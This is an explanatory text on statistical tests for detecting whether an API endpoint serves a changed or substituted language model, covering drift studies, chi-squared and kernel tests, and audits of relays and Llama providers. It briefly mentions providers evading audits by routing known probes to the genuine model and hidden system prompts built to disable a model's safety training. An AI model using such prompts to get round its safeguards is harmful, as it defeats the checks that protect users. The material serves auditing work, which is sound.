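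Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that neither version of GPT-4 could recognise primes, and that accuracy collapsed because the default answer had switched from "yes" to "no". Many people had taken the collapse as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. But all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite.

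They objected that the programming result measured formatting. The June version surrounded its code with marks that make the code display neatly in a chat window, and the judge rejected correct programs because of those marks.

Chen and colleagues expanded the study on 1 August. After they removed the extra text, 52% of GPT-4's programs passed in March and 70% in June, so the same answers now showed an improvement. The first score is useful to a company whose software ran GPT-4's output directly. Most of its programs would have failed in June because that version no longer followed the instruction to return only code. The second score is more useful to a programmer who copied code out of a chat window, since they would have been better off with the June version.

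The reply on prime numbers is less clear-cut. *LLM Drifts*, the study's online repository, reports that the researchers added more diverse queries to one task, and that GPT-4's new accuracy on primes was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. If half of the new numbers were composite, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. June's result is consistent with that, but March's is far too high, so the March version may have had some real ability, at least with easy numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise, so part of the disagreement may again come from the choice of numbers.

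Neither side disputes that the model's behaviour changed. In a test of $P = Q$, a switch from "yes" to "no" is very clear evidence of a change, and the all-prime set detected it well. The mistake was to read the change as a loss of ability. James Zou, one of the study's three researchers, told Scientific American that it is "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models are getting better or worse.

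The expanded study also has cases where accuracy barely moved although many answers changed. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by just 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. The changed answers were right nearly as often in June as in March, so they had little effect on accuracy. Random variation probably explains only part of this. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions, while repeated runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and repeated runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%.

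A score for one behaviour can also miss changes in others. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, a drop that a refusal rate captures. Over the same period, its responses to these questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 because it stopped explaining its refusals. A tester who stored only the refusal rate would have no record that the responses had become shorter.

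### Choosing the probes

In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) asked whether an evaluation measures something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt. A fingerprint always depends on its prompts, but the tester can choose prompts that make the result meaningful.

The first precaution is to choose the probes before looking at the data used for the test. Suppose a tester tries 20 unrelated probes on an unchanged model, each at a significance level of 0.05, and reports only the one with the largest difference. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Trying many probes first doesn't cause this problem if the test then uses new data. Bruckner chose his tasks and analysis in a pilot with 14 models, registered the plan publicly, and kept the pilot's data out of the main results.

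The probe also includes the settings and the rules for reading answers. Miao and colleagues fix the system prompt, the sampling settings, the list of possible answers and the program that sorts responses into them. They found that even minor changes to the configuration could trigger an alarm for some models. Leshin and colleagues use the same set of prompts for all endpoints and keep it after a change. Prompts tailored to one endpoint, such as those on which its top two tokens are nearly tied, can be more sensitive, but the tester may have to look for new ones once the model changes.

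Probes should also resemble the use the tester cares about. Gao and colleagues criticise audits that rely on short-answer benchmarks at temperature zero, because these check only the most probable answers to a narrow set of questions, while many users sample long texts. Asking for a favourite colour is a quick and sensitive way to detect a different model, but a company that uses a model to write code should include coding prompts and check the formatting as well as the result. If the questions have right answers, those answers should vary from question to question, so that a shift in the model's default answer isn't mistaken for a change in skill.

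Some responses will not fit the expected format. It is tempting to discard them, but they can contain the whole change. Suppose a tester asks a model to flip a coin 100 times in March and 100 times in April:

| Response | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 70 | 28 |
| Tails | 30 | 12 |
| Refusal or other text | 0 | 60 |

Among the valid answers, the share of heads is 70% in both months. A fingerprint without the last row would show no difference, although the model now fails to answer most of the time. Miao and colleagues therefore keep an "invalid" category in every distribution. Bruckner records refusals and invalid answers but leaves them out of the fingerprint, so that a new safety filter doesn't make a model look like a different one. That is reasonable for checking a model's identity, but detecting any change in behaviour requires counting them.

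A dishonest provider could also recognise published probes and send only those requests to the genuine model. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit, since there are endless ways to ask for a random colour, but he did not test whether rewording changes the answers. Until someone tests this, it is safer to write new probes in advance, keep them private, and use identical wording for the baseline and every later fingerprint.

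The tester should keep the raw responses alongside the summary. Chen and colleagues could recalculate their programming scores only because they still had the original text. A tester who had stored only the two percentages could not have found out why the score fell from 52% to 10%.

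## How are two fingerprints made of short answers compared?

If a probe allows only a few answers, its fingerprint is a row of counts. To compare two fingerprints, we can test whether their counts could plausibly come from the same distribution. Pearson's chi-squared test (1900) does this and gives a p-value, which the distance threshold Bruckner uses does not provide.

### Pearson's chi-squared test

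Suppose a probe asks a model to choose red, green or blue, and the tester has 1,000 baseline answers and 50 new ones. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of each colour's probability comes from pooling all 1,050 answers. Red accounts for 622 of them, or 59.2%, so about 29.6 of the 50 new answers should be red. The other expected counts follow in the same way:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
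| Baseline, observed | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Baseline, expected | 592.4 | 302.9 | 104.8 |
| New, observed | 22 | 18 | 10 |
| New, expected | 29.6 | 15.1 | 5.2 |

The test statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed counts $O$ and expected counts $E$, each divided by the expected count:

$$\chi^2=\sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

The six cells add up to about 7.17. More than half of that, 4.33, comes from the ten new "blue" answers, where the tester expected 5.2. The three baseline cells together add only 0.34.

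How large the statistic must be to be surprising depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. Here there are two degrees of freedom, because a tester who knows the totals and the numbers of new reds and new greens can fill in the rest of the table. In general, a comparison of two fingerprints with $C$ possible answers has $C-1$ degrees of freedom. With two degrees of freedom, the statistic for an unchanged model averages about 2 and has a probability of about 0.028 of being 7.17 or more. On this probe alone, a tester using a significance level of 0.05 would report a change.

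### Rare answers

That probability comes from the chi-squared distribution, which is only an approximation for counts. A common rule of thumb is that every cell should have an expected count of at least 5, and the cell for new "blue" answers barely meets it.

The approximation can fail badly below that. Suppose a model gave a valid answer all 1,000 times in the baseline, and now gives 49 valid answers and one refusal. The chi-squared statistic is 20.0 on one degree of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.000008. But if nothing has changed, the refusal was equally likely to be any of the 1,050 answers, so the chance of it falling in the new sample was 50 in 1,050, or 4.8%. The chi-squared p-value is therefore about 6,000 times too small. This error is likely when a large baseline is compared with a small new sample, because any answer too rare to appear in the baseline has a tiny expected count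 in the new row.

One remedy is to merge rare answers into a category such as "other". The tester has to choose the categories before seeing which answers are new, because the choice can change the conclusion. In the colour example, merging green with blue gives a p-value of 0.025 and merging red with green gives 0.024, but merging red with blue gives 0.37.

Another remedy is to replace the approximation with Fisher's exact test, which extends the refusal calculation to a whole table. The test adds up the probabilities of all tables that have the same row and column totals as the observed table and are no more likely than it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used it to compare how language models behaved in academic and practical contexts, because some expected counts were below 5.

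When a question has many possible answers, it is easier to keep the statistic and find its p-value by permutation. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) put 96 requests such as "Name a poet" to commercial endpoints four times each. Four answers are far too few for a chi-squared approximation, so Parikh measured the distance between each endpoint's answers and the pooled answers from other providers of the same model, then shuffled the labels within each question 1,000 times to see how often a distance as large arose by chance.

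### Combining several probes

Testers usually use several probes. Suppose the colour probe was one of five, and the other four each gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.5. Five independent probes on an unchanged model would produce at least one p-value of 0.028 or lower about 13% of the time, so the colour probe's result is weaker evidence of a change than it first appeared.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of probes. Here that gives about 0.14, so the tester no longer reports a change. The correction is valid no matter how the probes depend on each other, but it ignores every p-value except the smallest.

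The Cauchy combination test, which Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, developed for genetic studies, uses all of them. With equal weights, it converts each of the $J$ p-values and takes the average:

$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.028 becomes about 11.4. The average over the five probes is 2.29, which converts back to a combined p-value of about 0.13. The closeness to Bonferroni is no accident. For small values the tangent is roughly $1/(\pi p)$, so one small p-value among several at 0.5 comes out multiplied by about the number of probes. The two methods part when several probes point the same way, or when one probe matches suspiciously well:

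| p-values of the five probes | Cauchy combination | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0.028 and four of 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Three of 0.028 and two of 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 and four of 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.001, three of 0.5 and one of 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

Probes sent in one session share a server load and perhaps a machine, so their p-values may be correlated. This is a serious problem for most ways of combining p-values, but less so for the Cauchy method. The average of the converted values follows the same Cauchy distribution as each single value, whether the p-values are independent or identical. Liu and Xie proved that dependence between these extremes has little effect on how often very large values of $T$ occur, assuming that each pair of underlying test statistics is jointly normal. The approximation is therefore best for very small combined p-values. *The Cauchy Combination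 Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) later relaxed the assumptions and showed that, under some conditions, the test is at least as powerful as one based on the smallest p-value when the number of p-values grows very large.

This protects only against correlation between probes. If the 50 answers to a single probe depend on each other, that probe's p-value is wrong before it is combined with the others.

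### A trial with 16 models

Miao and colleagues used these methods together in October 2026 to audit relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. They used five multiple-choice probes, two in Chinese and three in English, at temperature 1 with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. For each of 16 models, they collected a baseline of 1,000 answers per probe from the developer's own service or, for two open-weight models, from servers they ran themselves. For each audit, they collected 50 new answers per probe (250 requests in all), ran a chi-squared test on each probe and combined the five p-values with the Cauchy test.

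Miao and colleagues tested 16 models. Each in turn was the model a relay claimed to serve, with each of the other 15 as a substitute, which made 240 pairs. They also included 16 honest controls, in which the claimed model answered. They ran 1,000 audits for every pair and control and averaged the p-values.

The average p-values were between about 0.50 and 0.63 for honest endpoints. A perfectly calibrated test would average 0.5, so these give no sign of widespread false alarms. For most substitutions, the average was between 0.0001 and 0.001. It could not be lower than 0.0001 because the procedure raises any smaller probe p-value to that figure. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 answering in place of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with an average of 0.0048. An average that low means that at most 9.5% of the audits had p-values above 0.05. The test therefore detected each of the 240 substitutions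 in at least 90% of audits, and most of them far more often.

For four of the claimed models, Miao and colleagues also report the share of correct decisions at a significance level of 0.05. This share is an average over 16 serving models, only one of which is the claimed model, so a test that rejected every endpoint would score 93.75%. With 50 answers per probe, the share exceeded 99.5% for all four claimed models. The error rates for the 16 serving models therefore add up to less than 8 percentage points, which means the false-alarm rate was below 8% for each claimed model. With ten answers per probe, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol still scored close to 100%, while DeepSeek Flash scored 97.8% and GLM-5.3 scored 91.5%, which is lower than the score of a test that always rejects.

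An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 for DeepSeek Flash and $0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The baselines, which a tester can reuse, cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

These were controlled conditions, with fixed endpoints and fixed routes to the providers. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a real audit depends on access to a trusted reference and on the relay treating the tester's requests like everyone else's. The Cauchy test offers no protection against a relay that recognises all five probes and sends them to the genuine model, but it offers some if the relay recognises only some of them. One unrecognised probe with a p-value of 0.0001 gives a combined p-value of about 0.0005 if the other four are unremarkable.

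### Naming the substitute and estimating its share

To find out which model is answering, Miao and colleagues compare the new counts with the stored fingerprints of candidate substitutes. They also allow for a relay that sends only a fraction $\pi$ of requests to the substitute and the rest to the claimed model. For each candidate $s$ and each possible fraction, they compute the log-likelihood

$$\ell(s,\pi)=\sum_j\sum_z n_j(z)\,\log\!\big[(1-\pi)\,\theta_{0,j}(z)+\pi\,\theta_{s,j}(z)\big]$$

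where $n_j(z)$ is the number of times the relay gave answer $z$ to probe $j$, and $\theta_{0,j}(z)$ and $\theta_{s,j}(z)$ are the probabilities of that answer for the claimed model and the candidate. The bracket is the probability that the mixture gives the answer. The combination of candidate and fraction with the highest total is the one under which the observed answers are most probable.

If the claimed model answers "heads" to a coin-flip probe 80% of the time, candidate A 30% and candidate B 50%, then a relay that answers "heads" in 65 of 100 requests could be sending 30% of its traffic to A or 50% to B, with the rest going to the claimed model. A second probe can distinguish these two cases. If the claimed model answers "red" 60% of the time, A 20% and B 90%, the relay would be expected to answer "red" 48% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second.

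An answer that never occurred in a candidate's baseline would have a probability of zero, so seeing it once would rule the candidate out. Miao and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.5 to every stored count.

In simulations where the substitute handled all the traffic, the method identified it 63% of the time with one answer per probe, 98% with five and 99.9% with ten. Estimating the substitute's share of traffic took more data. When a simulated relay sent half its requests to the substitute, the typical error was 6.1 percentage points with 50 answers per probe and 3.0 points with 200. With 500 answers, the error was below 2 points for every share reported.

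The simulated relay drew its answers from the same stored fingerprints that the method then used for identification, and the true substitute was always among the 15 candidates. The relay also chose a model for each request independently, with a constant probability. A real relay might switch models only at busy times, and then an estimate from a quiet hour would be of little use for judging the rest of the day. Miao and colleagues leave tests on live services that mix models to future work.

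Parikh's results from live endpoints support using likelihood rather than distance. Parikh built fingerprints of 94 models from their answers to one-word questions, then tried to identify each model from 40 further answers, one per question. Likelihood scoring identified the right model 92% of the time, against 65% for the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Bruckner uses. A single answer per question barely gives a distribution to compare, but likelihood scoring can still use each unusual answer as evidence.

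Parikh then examined 96 endpoints of 13 open models sold through OpenRouter. By likelihood, 92 of them were closest to the model they claimed to serve. The permutation test compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model. After correction for the number of endpoints, it flagged 22 as different, including 18 of the 92. An endpoint can therefore differ detectably from other providers' endpoints and still match its claimed model best.

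One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st among the 94 candidates. Parikh found independent evidence for the match in the billed token counts, which vary because models divide text into tokens differently. The endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages. These counts match Gemma 4's exactly, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but didn't address the token counts. Independent evidence matters because the method always picks the most similar model on its list, even when the true model isn't listed.

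### Changed settings on an unchanged model

Many relays alter requests, for instance by adding a system prompt. To see how this affects their test, Miao and colleagues kept four models the same and changed the configuration. They applied 26 changes to GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash and 13 of those to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and ran 100 audits for each combination of model and change.

The 11 changes classed as minor included the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and a shorter limit on output length. Claude failed at most 31% of audits under any of these, but the other three models often failed under some of them. The four moderate changes included a request for answers in lower case and one for answers in JSON, a format for structured data. DeepSeek failed at least 99% of audits under each of them. The 11 large changes included personas, instructions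 to favour the first or last option, and temperatures close to zero. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under those it received, and GLM-5.3 failed at least 94%.

Claude and DeepSeek also failed every audit under most of the large changes, but under some they passed all 100. Even an unchanged model should fail about 5 audits in 100, and at that rate the chance of passing all 100 is 0.6%. The procedure itself may be responsible. When all the answers to a probe are the same in both the baseline and the new sample, the procedure assigns that probe a p-value of 1, which the Cauchy formula converts to minus infinity. If the formula is applied literally, one such probe cancels any evidence from the other four. An instruction to always choose the first option could have this effect if the model already chose it every time on one of the probes. Leaving probes with identical answers out of the average would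 fix this.

Whether a model reasons before answering also affects its fingerprint. Another of Parikh's four mismatches was an endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 whose answers resembled the older Kimi K2. It replied without reasoning, while other providers' copies of K2.5 reasoned on every call. When Parikh switched reasoning off at those providers, the three copies that gave usable answers also resembled K2. The endpoint was therefore probably serving K2.5 with reasoning off, although the answers alone cannot rule out K2. System prompts affected identification less than they affected Miao and colleagues' test. With 31 questions asked twice, a generic prompt reduced identification accuracy from 98% to 89%, and a made-up persona reduced it to 86%.

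If a tester reads these rejections as proof of a substituted model, they all become false accusations. *AgentProv* (2026) raises this risk for text-based tests in general. Testers who care only about the model can reduce the risk in two ways.

Testers can widen the null hypothesis to cover every configuration that an honest provider might use. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, does this for longer answers. It runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, finds the threshold for each that would give 5% false alarms, and uses the highest. This can severely reduce a test's power. With thresholds set this way, adapted versions of two established tests, including Gao and colleagues', never detected a relay that substituted 10% of 200 answers.

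The alternative is to choose probes whose answers barely depend on the configuration. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It keeps only those that the reference model answers consistently under different prompts and settings. The answers need not be correct, because a consistent mistake identifies a model as well as a correct answer does. Across five models and six configurations, the method detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without a substitution. Gao and colleagues' test also detected all 60 substitutions but raised false alarms in 29 of the 30 other trials. IRIS, a method based on random choices, raised six false alarms and missed 12 substitutions. Because *KBF*'s probes are insensitive to settings, they are a poor choice for detecting changes.

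### Errors in the stored baseline

A baseline of 1,000 answers is itself a sample, and Miao and colleagues list its uncertainty among the problems still to solve. The chi-squared test allows for this uncertainty by treating the baseline as counts rather than known probabilities, so the false-alarm rate averaged over many baselines is about the chosen level. But a tester who reuses one stored baseline repeats the same sampling error in every audit.

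When an existing baseline is off by chance, comparing more new answers against it can make a false alarm about an unchanged endpoint more likely. Suppose a probe has two equally likely answers, but the baseline puts one of them at 53.2%, two standard errors too high. With 50 new answers, a test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 7% of the time, because chance variation in the new sample is larger than the baseline's error. With 1,000, the rate would be about 22%.

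The likelihood method treats the stored proportions as exact, so it ignores sampling error in the baseline. In the coin-flip example, a baseline of 1,000 answers leaves a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on the claimed model's 80%. An error of that size shifts the estimated share of traffic by about 2.5 points if the substitute answers "heads" 30% of the time, and by about 25 points if it does so 75% of the time. Collecting more new answers does not reduce this shift.

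Fang and colleagues build the uncertainty into the decision rule. They ask the reference model its own questions again and count how often its answers differ from the stored ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, this happened on 4.3% of 681 questions. They set the normal rate at the upper limit of a one-sided 99% confidence interval, about 6.4%, rather than at 4.3%, and reject a relay only if its mismatches significantly exceed that limit. GPT-4.1-nano had only 109 questions and a rate of 7.3%, which raises the limit to about 15%. A small calibration sample protects honest relays but reduces the test's power, since a substitute that disagreed with the stored answers 12% of the time would stay within the limit.

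## How are two collections of longer texts compared?

Counting identical answers works for one-word probes, but longer texts almost never repeat. If two answers from an unchanged model have a 70% chance of sharing the next token whenever all earlier tokens match, their first five tokens will match in 17% of cases, their first ten in 3%, and their first 50 in about one case in 56 million.

Gao and colleagues compared a test that counts exact matches with one that gives credit for partial matches. They used answers from Llama-3 8B and from quantised copies of it, with about ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The table shows how often each test detected a quantised copy at a 5% significance level.

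| Prompts | Exact matches, 4-bit copy | Exact matches, 8-bit copy | Partial matches, 4-bit copy | Partial matches, 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages in five languages | 5% | 4% | 93% | 79% |
| Wikipedia passages in English | 5% | 4% | 49% | 11% |
| Wikipedia passages in French | 6% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Programming problems | 77% | 16% | 100% | 32% |

On prose, exact matching did no better than raising alarms at random in 5% of trials. It did better on code, probably because a model often writes the same few lines again. The choice of prompts also mattered for partial matches. The 8-bit copy was nearly undetectable in English but obvious in French, so a tester who sent only English prompts could have missed a change that affected French-speaking users.

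### Maximum mean discrepancy

The partial-match test is based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed for data of many kinds. It starts from a kernel, which in statistics is a function $k$ that scores how similar two items are. (GPU kernels are unrelated.) If $x$ and $x'$ are two independent answers from the baseline distribution $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the new distribution $Q$, then

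$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the baseline, plus the average similarity within the new answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If nothing has changed, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Gao and colleagues call this quantity the MMD, without "squared".

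Their preferred kernel is the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose a model answers a prompt with "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat" in March, and with "a cat sat", "a dog ran" and "a dog sat" in April. Treating each word as a token, the tester counts matches for every pair of different answers:

| Pairs | Matching positions | Average |
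|---|---|---|
| March with March | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| April with April | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 |
| March with April | 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.00 |

The estimate is 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 1.00, or 1.33. The tester never pairs an answer with itself, because that would inflate the similarity within each group. Exact matching would give an estimate of zero here, since no two of the six sentences are identical.

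To judge whether 1.33 is large, the tester can run a permutation test. There are ten ways to divide six sentences into two groups of three. The division by month gives 1.33, and so does the one that puts the three cats in one group and the three dogs in the other. The p-value is therefore 2/10, or 0.2, and six short sentences are too few to establish a change. Four other divisions give −0.89. Gretton and colleagues point out that this estimate can be negative even though the true distance cannot.

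For the Hamming kernel, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\sum_i\sum_v\big[P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\big]^2$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the probability that the baseline model writes token $v$ at position $i$. The test thus depends only on how often each token occurs at each position, and small samples give much better estimates of these frequencies than of the probabilities of whole texts.

When there are several prompts, Gao and colleagues compare answers only within the same prompt, then average the results. They also tried a kernel that counts every run of tokens two answers share. It can in principle detect any difference, but it was much slower to compute and usually less powerful at these sample sizes.

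### Energy distance

Energy distance applies the same idea to distances instead of similarities:

$$D_E(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}[d(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[d(x,x')]-\mathbb{E}[d(y,y')]$$

In the example, let $d$ be the number of positions at which two sentences differ. The average $d$ is 2 between the months and 1.33 within each month, so the energy distance is 2 × 2 − 1.33 − 1.33, which is again 1.33.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had developed the two measures separately, but Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that they are equivalent up to a constant factor, which explains the agreement. Any suitable kernel defines a distance $d(x,y)=k(x,x)+k(y,y)-2k(x,y)$, and the energy distance computed with that $d$ is exactly twice the squared MMD. For the Hamming kernel, this $d$ is twice the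 number of differing positions, so the energy distance computed with the number of differing positions itself equals the squared MMD.

A tester choosing between the methods is therefore choosing how to score a pair of texts. Leshin and colleagues, whose monitoring system converts answers into embeddings (lists of numbers), compute an energy distance for each prompt and add up the results. With ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings, the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. Given enough data, such a test can miss a change only if the change leaves the distribution of embeddings the same.

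### What the Hamming test detects

Gao and colleagues ran their main simulations on five models from Meta and Mistral, using ten sets of 25 Wikipedia passages. They compared each full-precision model with four altered copies of itself. Three copies stored the weights at 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit precision, and the fourth added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate across these alterations was 77.4%.

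Results varied widely around that median. The test always detected the watermark in Llama-3 8B but only 54% of the time in Llama-3.1 70B. It was weakest on the 16-bit copies, where its power rose only slowly as the number of answers per prompt increased to 100. Other tests reached full power on these copies with enough data, so converting a model from 32 to 16 bits evidently changes its outputs, but mostly in ways that token frequencies at each position don't capture.

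When the endpoint ran at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test detected the change at least 97% of the time for all three models tried. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through the data.

These results come from comparing tokens, but many commercial services return only plain text, and different models divide text into tokens differently. The tester then has to compare characters instead. If two answers differ early on by one long word, the characters after it no longer line up, which makes the comparison much noisier. For Llama-3 8B, the detection rate fell from 93% to 38% for the 4-bit copy and from 79% to 30% for the 8-bit copy. With 50 answers per prompt instead of ten, the rates rose to 100% and 96%.

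Even when it compared characters and used ten answers per prompt, the test always detected a model from a different family. Replacements within the Llama family were harder to detect. When Llama-3.1 8B answered in place of Llama-3.1 70B, a swap a provider might plausibly make to save money, the test detected it only 53% of the time.

### The audit of summer 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. They repeated each test on ten samples at a 1% significance level and flagged an endpoint if at least half the tests rejected it. For the smaller models, they used programming and chat prompts as well as Wikipedia passages, and corrected for the number of prompt sets. Each audit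 cost less than $1.

Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two of four at Groq and one of four at Fireworks. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra, Together, Replicate and Anyscale passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

The count of 11 is slightly uncertain, because Amazon's Llama-3 70B had a rejection rate of 58% in the overall results but only 32% in the results for Wikipedia passages. Replicate's copy of the same model passed with a rate of 48%.

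A pass also meant less for some models than for others. Gao and colleagues applied the same procedure to altered copies that they ran themselves:

| Model | 4-bit copy flagged | 8-bit copy flagged | Watermarked copy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 12% | 45% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 92% | 6% |

A provider could therefore have served either 8B model at 8-bit precision with little risk of failing the test. Together openly said it quantised models, and all four of its endpoints passed.

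The audit could not establish why an endpoint failed, but the texts contain some clues. One prompt ended partway through a citation for a book of interviews about horror films. Meta's weights continued it with various publishers and years, while all three published continuations from Perplexity gave "New York: St. Martin's Press, 1988". Gao and colleagues infer that Perplexity's outputs were less varied. A lower temperature could cause this without any change to the weights, but would not easily explain why Perplexity's copies also did so badly on programming problems.

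The audit is good evidence that providers served the same named model in measurably different forms, but it does not show what any of these companies serves today. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints during the study, and by October 2024 Together had changed the template it wrapped around prompts for Llama 3.1.

### Distance and accuracy

The MMD is a distance, so it also estimates how large a deviation is. Gao and colleagues define it with kernels scaled so that an answer compared with itself scores 1. On that scale, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about 0.03 from Meta's version, which is as far as Meta's version was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

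A large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. Gao and colleagues compared distances between versions with differences in their accuracy on 20 programming problems and found a moderate correlation, with an $R^2$ of 0.392. The distance therefore accounts for about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap, and it does not predict which version is better. The results for Llama-3.1 8B show how loose the connection can be:

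| Version | Accuracy | Audit result on the same problems |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's weights, 32-bit | 67% | Baseline |
| Meta's weights, 16-bit | 39% | Baseline |
| Azure | 72% | Passed |
| Fireworks | 68% | Failed |
| Amazon | 52% | Failed |
| Groq | 26% | Failed |
| Perplexity | 6% | Failed |

Fireworks failed every repetition of the test, yet its accuracy was within a point of the 32-bit baseline. Amazon's version was worse than one baseline and better than the other. The distance between two inaccurate versions can also be large. Perplexity's copy wrote incorrect code while a 4-bit copy produced nonsense, so the distance between them was large even though their accuracy was almost the same. Gao and colleagues recommend treating a large distance as a reason to check the quality of the answers by hand, and this correlation supports little more than that.

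### Ranking each answer against a trusted copy

The Hamming test needs repeated answers to the same prompt, and a dishonest provider might notice the repetition. The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt, so its requests can look like ordinary traffic. In exchange, the tester must run a trusted copy of the model. The test works as follows:

1. The tester sends a prompt to the endpoint once and generates 100 answers to it with the local copy.
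2. The local copy scores all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, the tester looks up its rank among all the tokens that the local copy could have written at that point, with 1 for the most probable. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up entirely of top choices scores zero.
3. The tester finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores.
4. After doing this for 100 prompts, the tester checks whether the 100 results are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

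If the endpoint's answer to prompt $i$ scores higher than $b_i$ of the $m$ local answers and ties with $t_i$ of them, its randomised rank is

$$r_i=\frac{b_i+U_i\,t_i}{m}$$

Here $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the fraction of ties that count. An answer that scores higher than 62 of 100 local answers and ties with four has a rank of 0.64 if $U_i$ is 0.5. Without $U_i$, frequent ties would bunch the ranks at certain values even for an honest endpoint.

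If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is effectively one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. A substitute model tends to produce tokens that are unlikely under the claimed model, which moves ranks towards 1. A lower temperature than claimed moves them towards 0.

To measure unevenness, Zhu and colleagues sort the $n$ ranks from lowest to highest, writing $r_{(i)}$ for the $i$th, and use the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

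$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-\tfrac12}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Four well-spread ranks of 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

The test can also miss changes, because two different texts can have the same score and pooling the prompts can hide opposite shifts. For example, if half the prompts gave ranks spread evenly below 0.5 and the other half gave ranks spread evenly above it, the combined ranks would look uniform.

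Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the Hamming test on real user prompts, with answers of up to 30 tokens at temperature 0.5. They simulated a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a quantised copy of the model, and averaged the detection rate over all fractions from 0 to 100%. A test that raised an alarm at random in 5% of trials would score 5% on this measure.

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, Hamming test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, Hamming test |
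|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |

The rank test was better than the Hamming test at detecting 4-bit copies, though only barely for Llama. Both tests failed on 8-bit copies. For Mistral and Gemma, the rank test scored exactly what random alarms would. Programming and mathematics prompts gave similar results, and the rank test's best score for any 8-bit copy was 25%, for Llama on mathematics. It did much better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safety training, scoring 86% to 90%, while the Hamming test scored 75% to 82%.

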